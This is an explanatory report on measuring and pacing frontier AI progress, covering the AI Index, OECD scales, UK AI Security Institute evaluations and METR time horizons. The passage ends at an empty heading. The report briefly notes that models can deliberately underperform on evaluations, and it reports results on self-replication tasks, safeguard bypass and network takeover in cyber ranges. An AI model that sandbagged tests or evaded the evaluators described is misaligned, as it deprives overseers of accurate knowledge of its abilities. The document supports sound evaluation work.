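# Monitoring and Steering the Pace of AI Progress

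## What it means to track and to steer AI progress

Tracking AI progress means measuring how much more AI systems can do than they could a year or a month earlier. Steering it means using those measurements to influence which abilities developers build, and how quickly. Governments, universities, non-profit research groups and AI companies all publish some measurements, but steering is newer and more disputed than tracking.

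Most of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Capability means what a model can do, not what its developer allows it to do or what it tends to do. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to.

### How developers build a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a program with many simple units. Billions of adjustable numbers determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers set these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand.

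In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data. The network predicts what comes next, and after each error the training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to improve later predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained for a particular task.

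The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them, so the developer can run very many attempts without a human judge.

People then use the model, which also takes computing power. Developers have found that a model does better on hard problems if it works through intermediate steps before answering, so the same model's performance can vary with how much computation it uses per question. The first users are often the company's own staff. This internal deployment can begin well before any public release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles it out as something outsiders know especially little about.

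Progress can come from any of these stages. For most of the past decade it came largely from more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better methods achieve more with the same computation, and better data also helps. Some researchers, for example, have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. During 2025, gains came increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from increases in size.

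The newest source of AI progress is the work of AI systems themselves. They now write code for experiments, help to run them and analyse the results. If this produces better AI systems, those can do more of the next round of work, a loop called recursive self-improvement. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) called the evidence for this loop limited and noted that a shortage of computing power could hold it back. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Amodei has an insider's view of one company and a stake in the policy he recommends, so his claim needs measurements to support it.

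### What there is to measure

Input measures count the resources that go into development, such as money, staff and computing power, with training compute as the standard example. Output measures record what the finished model can do, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. By the end of 2025, the leading models correctly answered more than 80% of the graduate-level science questions in one benchmark, GPQA. Process measures describe how the research gets done. For instance, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how AI researchers divide their working time. A team that has stopped writing code and spends its days checking code from AI systems is doing a different job, even if its headcount is unchanged.

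Input measures, such as the amount of computing power a company plans to use for a training run, provide information about a model before it exists. But better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of computation produces. Output measures are closer to what people care about, but they require a finished or half-finished model. Good test results also often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

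Process measures could reveal a change in the research itself before any benchmark does. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private, so Chan and colleagues suggest that some figures should go only to auditors or to government. They don't think any single measure is enough. Their example of a worrying combination is a company that hands more high-stakes decisions to AI while the number of defects in its AI-generated research rises.

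### Speed and direction

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast AI capabilities advance, short of stopping. The word spread in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a stated level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction. For Amodei, pacing means that companies take long enough to align their models (roughly, to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend) and to put safeguards on them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Amodei rules out a halt to training, but *How to pace the US frontier* includes a temporary halt among its options, as a stopgap, so people disagree about where pacing ends and pausing begins.

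The idea of changing the direction of technological progress dates back at least to *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to keep everyone from developing it, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that would put vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons.

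The 2022 preprint on differential technology development by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues aimed to be the first academic article to work the principle out in full. It credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although his 2002 essay already defines it. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the preprint, repeats its wording in *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." His examples of such interactions are carbon capture, which makes a coal plant less harmful; seat belts, which protect people without changing the basic technology of the car; and clean energy, which can replace fossil fuels altogether. For AI, the approach would favour progress on safety methods over progress on capability, and funders have since built spending programmes on that idea.

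The new wording is better because it is about how each technology affects the risk from another, so nobody has to sort technologies into good and bad ones. But someone still has to guess that effect in advance. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and Sandberg concedes that the approach works less well for such technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

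A concern with the order in which technologies arrive can also favour moving quickly. In his 2002 essay, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, arguing that it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology.

### From a measurement to a change

For a measurement to influence how AI develops, a chain of five links has to hold:

1. There is a valid measure, one that moves when the thing of interest moves and stays put otherwise.
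2. Someone who could respond, or could alert those who can, sees the result in time.
3. There is a level at which the result calls for action.
4. Some body has the power to act.
5. The action changes what developers build, or when they build it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives two conditions for managing a technology's risks: enough knowledge to choose a response and enough control to carry it out. The five links split these conditions into more steps, since a government can have excellent data and full legal authority and still do nothing because nobody has decided what number would be too high.

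Even an accurate measurement comes late if it waits for a model's public release, because the company may already have used the model internally for months, perhaps to build the next one. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

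The hardest part may be setting the level at which a measure calls for action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem with the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, questioning what value would indicate excessive risk. One of those measures examines defects in past research to see how much human and automated review each had received. This is informative, but it is a lagging indicator and gives no clear point at which a company should stop automating.

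A research group can publish a worrying figure but cannot order anyone to respond to it. Companies can restrain themselves, though Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. Even a government with clear authority may have little effect. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely failed because computer code is easy to copy. After looking at many attempts to restrict technologies, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Frontier AI meets the first condition, at least while training takes tens of thousands of chips, but it is in high demand.

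A complete chain might look like this. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70%, to run models for outside customers, which leaves less for research. Third parties with access to internal models could measure capability on a single index, and the government would adjust the minimum based on the results. Much would depend on the trigger, meaning how large an adjustment a given rate of increase in capability justifies. Each of the nine cases that follow is judged by which of the five links hold and where the chain breaks.

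### Collingridge's dilemma

The need to change a technology tends to become apparent only after change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem in 1980. An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

The car is a good example. In 1905 an officer of Britain's Automobile Club prepared evidence for a royal commission on motor cars. According to the selection printed in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, people disliked cars mainly because of the dust they raised on suburban and country roads. A regulator acting on those complaints would have treated road surfaces and done nothing about exhaust fumes. By the time governments began to clean up exhausts, millions of polluting cars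 were on the road, and industries had an interest in keeping them there.

Still, governments did clean them up, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses such cases to argue that the dilemma is real but not absolute. Regulators could catch up because the pollutants were familiar substances, even where the technology was new, and because the damage happened slowly enough for late regulation to work. The article's list of harder cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes AI fairly well.

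The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar dilemma, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Amodei's essay gives an example of the risk of acting early. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

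Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists several that later writers have neglected, including keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Tracking and pacing can both be seen as remedies of this kind. Better measurement provides some of the needed knowledge earlier, and slower development leaves more time before change becomes expensive.

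### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people stand to gain or lose by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 to describe monetary policy, where a statistical pattern tends to break down once a central bank starts using it to guide decisions.

AI benchmarks offer a simple case. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score higher without being more capable. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, since benchmark questions circulate on the internet, but a company that advertises its scores has little reason to look hard for it.

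Legal limits would reverse companies' incentives. If the law capped measured capability, a company would gain from a low score. If it capped training compute, the company would gain from shifting computation to stages the rule does not count, such as when the model is used, where developers have already found large improvements. A measure can therefore work well as a description for years and then fail soon after a law begins to rely on it. Lifland and colleagues would include some private benchmarks in any official index, because companies cannot easily train on questions they have never seen. But outsiders cannot easily check those questions, so they would have to trust whoever keeps them.

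## The AI Index and the case for measurement by governments

Regular public tracking of AI began at Stanford University, which in December 2014 launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) to assess the field and its effects on society at intervals over a century. Its first report came out in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). An expert panel that reports every few years can weigh evidence carefully, but it doesn't produce numbers that people can compare from year to year.

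The AI Index, which grew out of AI100, was an attempt to provide such numbers. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived it. "In many ways, we are flying blind," Shoham said in Stanford News (2017) when the first edition appeared. That edition had 18 metrics, according to Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress, industry growth*. The number of academic papers containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" had risen ninefold since 1996, and the number of active American AI start-ups fourteenfold since 2000. The group hoped the Index would become a baseline for the field, as a share index is for a stock market.

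Most of these metrics tracked activity around AI, such as course enrolments, job openings, web searches and media mentions. These can all rise in a boom even if the systems barely improve. Only the comparisons with human performance measured what AI could do, in areas such as speech recognition, question answering and computer vision.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, concentrated on capability. In 2017 it gathered benchmark results from research papers, review articles, blogs and specialist websites, put them in a public notebook of text and code, and invited researchers to add their own. EFF wanted to learn which types of AI it needed to start legal, political and technical work on. The project lasted less than a year, and EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017) now carries a notice that nobody has updated it since. The AI Index continued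 and became an annual report.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made the case for giving this job to governments. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, had also worked on the AI Index. They observe that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by convening experts when a problem came up, which was slow. Yet AI research constantly produces usable data, because researchers publish their papers and compete on shared benchmarks. The technologies that caught governments by surprise, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, had also spent years in development, so officials could have anticipated them.

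Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to examine AI products already in use and to track new capabilities as they emerged. Their example for products was facial recognition testing. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark proposed replacing such one-off audits with continuous testing.

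For new capabilities, they suggested counting papers to see what researchers were working on and following benchmark scores to see where they were making progress. They also suggested tracking inputs, including computing power, data, talent and money. Some of their measures concern the direction of progress as well as its speed. Researchers had made harder versions of ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, using cartoons, sculptures and naturally confusing photographs. A government could track scores on both the original and the harder versions to see whether reliability was improving as fast as accuracy.

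Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should hire their own staff for the core of this work, set its objectives, and keep the main datasets and search tools, while contracting out some of the research. In-house staff would be closer to the officials who needed the results and would build up technical knowledge that other departments could use. They also worried that trackers run by think tanks or companies might not last. EFF's notebook is one example. They gave another themselves, an annual contest for warehouse robots that Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped, as they understood it, because progress had disappointed the company. A government would want to keep measuring in that case, because evidence of slow progress is also useful.

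They foresaw six uses for the results:

- checking whether products comply with regulation
- ranking products publicly, so that companies compete to be fair or energy-efficient
- setting standards for impact assessments
- comparing countries' strengths in AI
- directing research money
- giving early warning of risks and opportunities

Several of these would speed AI up. One suggested pilot project was to pay for better tests in commercially important areas to accelerate progress there, and comparisons between countries can easily become an argument for racing. The proposal is a case for governments knowing more about AI, and it leaves open whether they should use that knowledge to speed AI up or slow it down.

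Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body that has no connection to the right departments and produces information nobody needs for a decision. They proposed starting with small pilots, each addressing a specific policy problem for a known user inside government. They also acknowledged that some fields, including robotics, lacked good measures, and that no dataset could capture all of AI's effects on society.

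According to a footnote in the proposal, governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. This limit now looks like the proposal's most dated feature, since it would leave officials unable to see any model that a company was still using only internally.

### What governments and international bodies have built

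The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body known for comparing its members' economies and schools, has produced a scorecard for AI. It worked with more than 50 outside experts to develop nine indicators drawn from human psychology, each with a five-level scale that rises to full human equivalence. For each indicator, an expert group placed the best existing systems on a level, gave its reasons and described what systems would have to do to reach the next level. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

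A minister can understand a five-level scale without technical training, and a developer can't raise its rating by training on leaked questions. But five levels are coarse, so AI could improve a good deal without moving up a level. The ratings were also months old when they came out in June 2025, because the experts had finalised them in November 2024 (OECD, 2025).

The *International AI Safety Report* relies on other people's measurements. The countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Its main finding on capability is that AI is improving rapidly, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work.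 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for so many governments to support the report, but it also means that none of the findings is tied to a threshold for action.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, comes closest to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. Its own staff had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, using automatically marked questions, long written tasks, simulated computer networks, and trials that compare people working with and without AI. For two years AISI shared most of its results only with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It first published the trends in December 2025. The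 table gives some of the changes reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| What the Institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
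| Expert time needed to get round a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours (a different model, six months later) |

The Institute also estimated that models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling at least every eight months. A time horizon, a measure that the non-profit METR developed, is how long an expert would need for the tasks that models can complete half the time. In one of the trials with people, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

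These numbers are better evidence about dangerous capabilities than a count of papers, but they are probably too low. In two weeks, the Institute's staff raised a model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points only by improving the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Models can also underperform deliberately, although as of December 2025 the Institute had seen this only when it told them to. But the tasks are simplified, and the Institute warns that success on its self-replication tests doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

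### A test that lasted one use

The Institute's hardest tests of hacking ability use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over. The trends report of December 2025 said that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of a small, weakly defended company network, a 32-step exercise that the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version soon solved the Institute's other range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

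The Institute warned in April that networks without real defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. The first models to beat it did so the first time the Institute tested them. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success as $168. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive.

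The result has limits because the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, a test that two models pass every time can no longer show which of them is stronger, or how much stronger the next one is. A government relying on that test knows that capability has passed a certain point, but has to build another test to learn how far.

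### Have the measurements changed any decisions?

Gender Shades, an early audit, is the clearest case of a measurement changing a product. Whittlestone and Clark report that IBM responded directly by updating its facial recognition system to reduce the bias. Academic researchers carried out the audit, but they built on a dataset and methods from NIST, so government measurement contributed to it.

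Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded quickly to the cyber results, telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once. This advice is useful to possible victims of an attack, but it does not affect the pace of development. Whittlestone and Clark had suggested a similar response in 2021, when they wrote that a government that noticed a surge in AI for hacking might spend more on cyber defence. The Institute's finding did not prompt OpenAI's own risk rating either. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its term for the level concerned, when it launched the model about two weeks before the Institute published its finding.

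The Institute has plausibly influenced safeguards, but its effect is hard to isolate. It attacks companies' models to find weaknesses that the companies can fix, and some models have become far harder to break. But several companies added new layers of protection over the same period, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

It is harder still to point to a law, a budget or a delayed release that followed from a particular finding in the AI Index, the OECD indicators or the *International AI Safety Report*. The safety report's publishers said it would inform discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026 (PR Newswire, 2026), but that kind of influence is hard to trace. Even the British institute, which closely resembles the 2021 proposal, may owe nothing to it. The reports may still have had an effect, since officials seldom name the document that changed their minds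 and the Institute delivered its early results in private. But these cases don't show that public scorecards have altered the pace of AI.

### Late reports and limited access

A common complaint is that annual reports arrive too late. The OECD published its ratings more than six months after the experts made their judgements. At the Institute's eight-month doubling time, the length of hacking task that models could complete would have grown by about two-thirds or more over that period. By May 2026 AISI was describing a doubling every few months, and at that rate the same delay would leave the ratings even further out of date.

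The publishers have partly answered this by reporting more often. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) issued its second "key update" in November of that year, between annual editions, and the Institute now publishes results on individual models within weeks. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish a single measurement, which reduces uncertainty once, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. A yearly volume can still establish the long-run trend better than a series of separate test results, but it is unsuitable for warnings that someone has to act on.

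Access to information about AI development is a harder problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if governments cannot see what developers are doing, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. Since the early 2020s, some jurisdictions have moved towards requiring reports on large training runs, which would cover part of this list.

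Cooperation has nonetheless given the British institute much more than the customer-level access that Whittlestone and Clark asked for. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its cyber safeguards, which no customer could have done. But the tests ran from 10 to 13 November, close to the launch, when OpenAI had already built the model and could have been using it internally. Both models that beat the Zero Energy range also came from one company. The Institute expects to test other companies' models in future, but the range does not yet allow comparisons across the industry.

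A government without special access could still test open-weight models, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The trends report put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so testing them would show officials roughly where the frontier was that long ago. AI can advance considerably in that time. In 2026, models went from first taking over the Institute's small network to defeating its hardest range in about seven months.

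## METR's time horizon: capability measured in hours of human work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) wanted a scale that would stay useful longer than tests like the British institute's cyber ranges and could compare GPT-2, a crude text generator from 2019, with today's models. It chose to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A four-hour task is usually harder than a four-minute one, and both can be placed on the same scale.

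*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, but people often misread it. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model is typically several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

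### How the method works

METR first times people on the tasks. For the 2025 paper, it hired specialists in software, machine learning and security, averaging about five years' experience, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody had succeeded at a task, the researchers estimated its length.

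Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. It works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success if the score reaches human level and as a failure otherwise, even if the model completed part of the task.

METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

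P(success) = sigmoid(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes every doubling of task length a step of the same size. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

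Under this formula, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives a probability of 0.8. The sigmoid reaches 0.8 when its input is about 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the one-hour horizon. That makes it about a fifth as long, or 12 minutes.

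The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's measured horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year. A one-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 3.3 hours with a doubling time of 212 days, and to about 17 hours with a doubling time of 89 days.

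### The 2025 paper

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, security and general reasoning, which take from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which all take under a minute, because the early models failed everything longer. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

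Kwa and colleagues tested frontier models on these tasks, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 50 to 60 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter, about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it doubled at almost the same rate.

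Four checks tested whether the trend depended on the choice of tasks:

- Without the very short tasks, and with only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 191 days.
- The researchers scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of faults in real open-source software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, against 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The authors suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest tasks.
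- On five real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times and not the staff's.

A horizon therefore describes a capable newcomer's hours. An employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in minutes.

METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon, because if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes. The slope also matters more for forecasting. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, METR calculated that the old trend would take 4.8 years to reach a working month of 167 hours. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

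### Faster growth and a ceiling

METR revised the suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes 228 tasks, including 31 that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but growth in recent years looked faster.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | 212 days | 3.3 times |
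| since 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| since 2023 | revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | original | 109 days | 10 times |
| since 2024 | revised | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of this speed-up comes from the revision of the task suite, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But on the original suite, growth since 2024 was also well above the long-run rate, so the revision can't explain all of the speed-up.

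Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found another distortion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. The distortion can't explain the later rise in the longest horizon, from about an hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

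The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It lowered the estimate in March after finding that its curve-fitting had wrongly included a penalty term, an error explained in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 95% confidence interval still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

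The intervals are this wide because METR needs many tasks near a model's 50% point, including some the model fails, to locate that point precisely. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the revised suite nearly saturated. In May, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

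Longer tasks are expensive to add. At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's wage that Kwa and colleagues use for cost comparisons, one human attempt at a 40-hour task would cost about $5,700. METR needs several successful attempts to get a decent average, and nearly four in ten human attempts at HCAST tasks failed or proved unusable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131, so growth is still rapid but has not clearly sped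 up again.

Results differed on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

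### Objections to the choice of tasks

Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR acknowledges this, and says its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The rate of progress may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which both suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that other work may not have sped up in the same way.

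Longer tasks in the suite also tend to require more expertise. Anyone who uses computers can pick out a shell script, but one of the eight-hour tasks calls for custom code for graphics chips. A model that moves up the scale might therefore be gaining specialist knowledge rather than the ability to stay on track through a long task. Kwa and colleagues did try to match people to tasks in their own field, and they expected most HCAST tasks to be within reach of someone with a few years' experience. Their best evidence comes from failed attempts. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Long tasks require noticing that something isn't working and trying something else, so the gains weren't only in knowledge.

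The people METR timed may also have differed in skill from task to task. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could distort the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, raises this problem but does not test it, for lack of data. It does test other ways of handling the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. Individual horizons were less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

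The most practically important objection is that the tasks are too clean. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people, and rarely let a single mistake ruin the attempt. METR agrees that this makes the models look more capable, and reports that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It responds that models improved at the same rate on messier tasks. But no task scored above 8 on its 16-point messiness scale, and writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the check didn't cover the kind of work people most want to know about.

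*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares chart-based horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google found for real work inside their companies. The chart-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. They aren't METR measurements, but extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. If the 33-fold gap is real and constant, then at one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons for real work are about a year and a half behind the chart. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. A growing gap would be a bigger problem for METR, since it would put the trend in doubt as well as the level, but four months of data from one company are too little to settle whether the gap is growing.

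In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, objects to the 50% standard because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. On the worked example's curve, the 99% horizon would be about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, or 18 seconds for a model with a one-hour horizon. METR replies that it can't measure the 99% horizon reliably. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model will fail 1% of the time. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. A discussion of 2026 data in *METR Time Horizons* casts some doubt on this, noting that the 50% and 80% figures had begun to diverge, possibly because of noise in the 50% estimates.

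### Forecasts, policy and decisions

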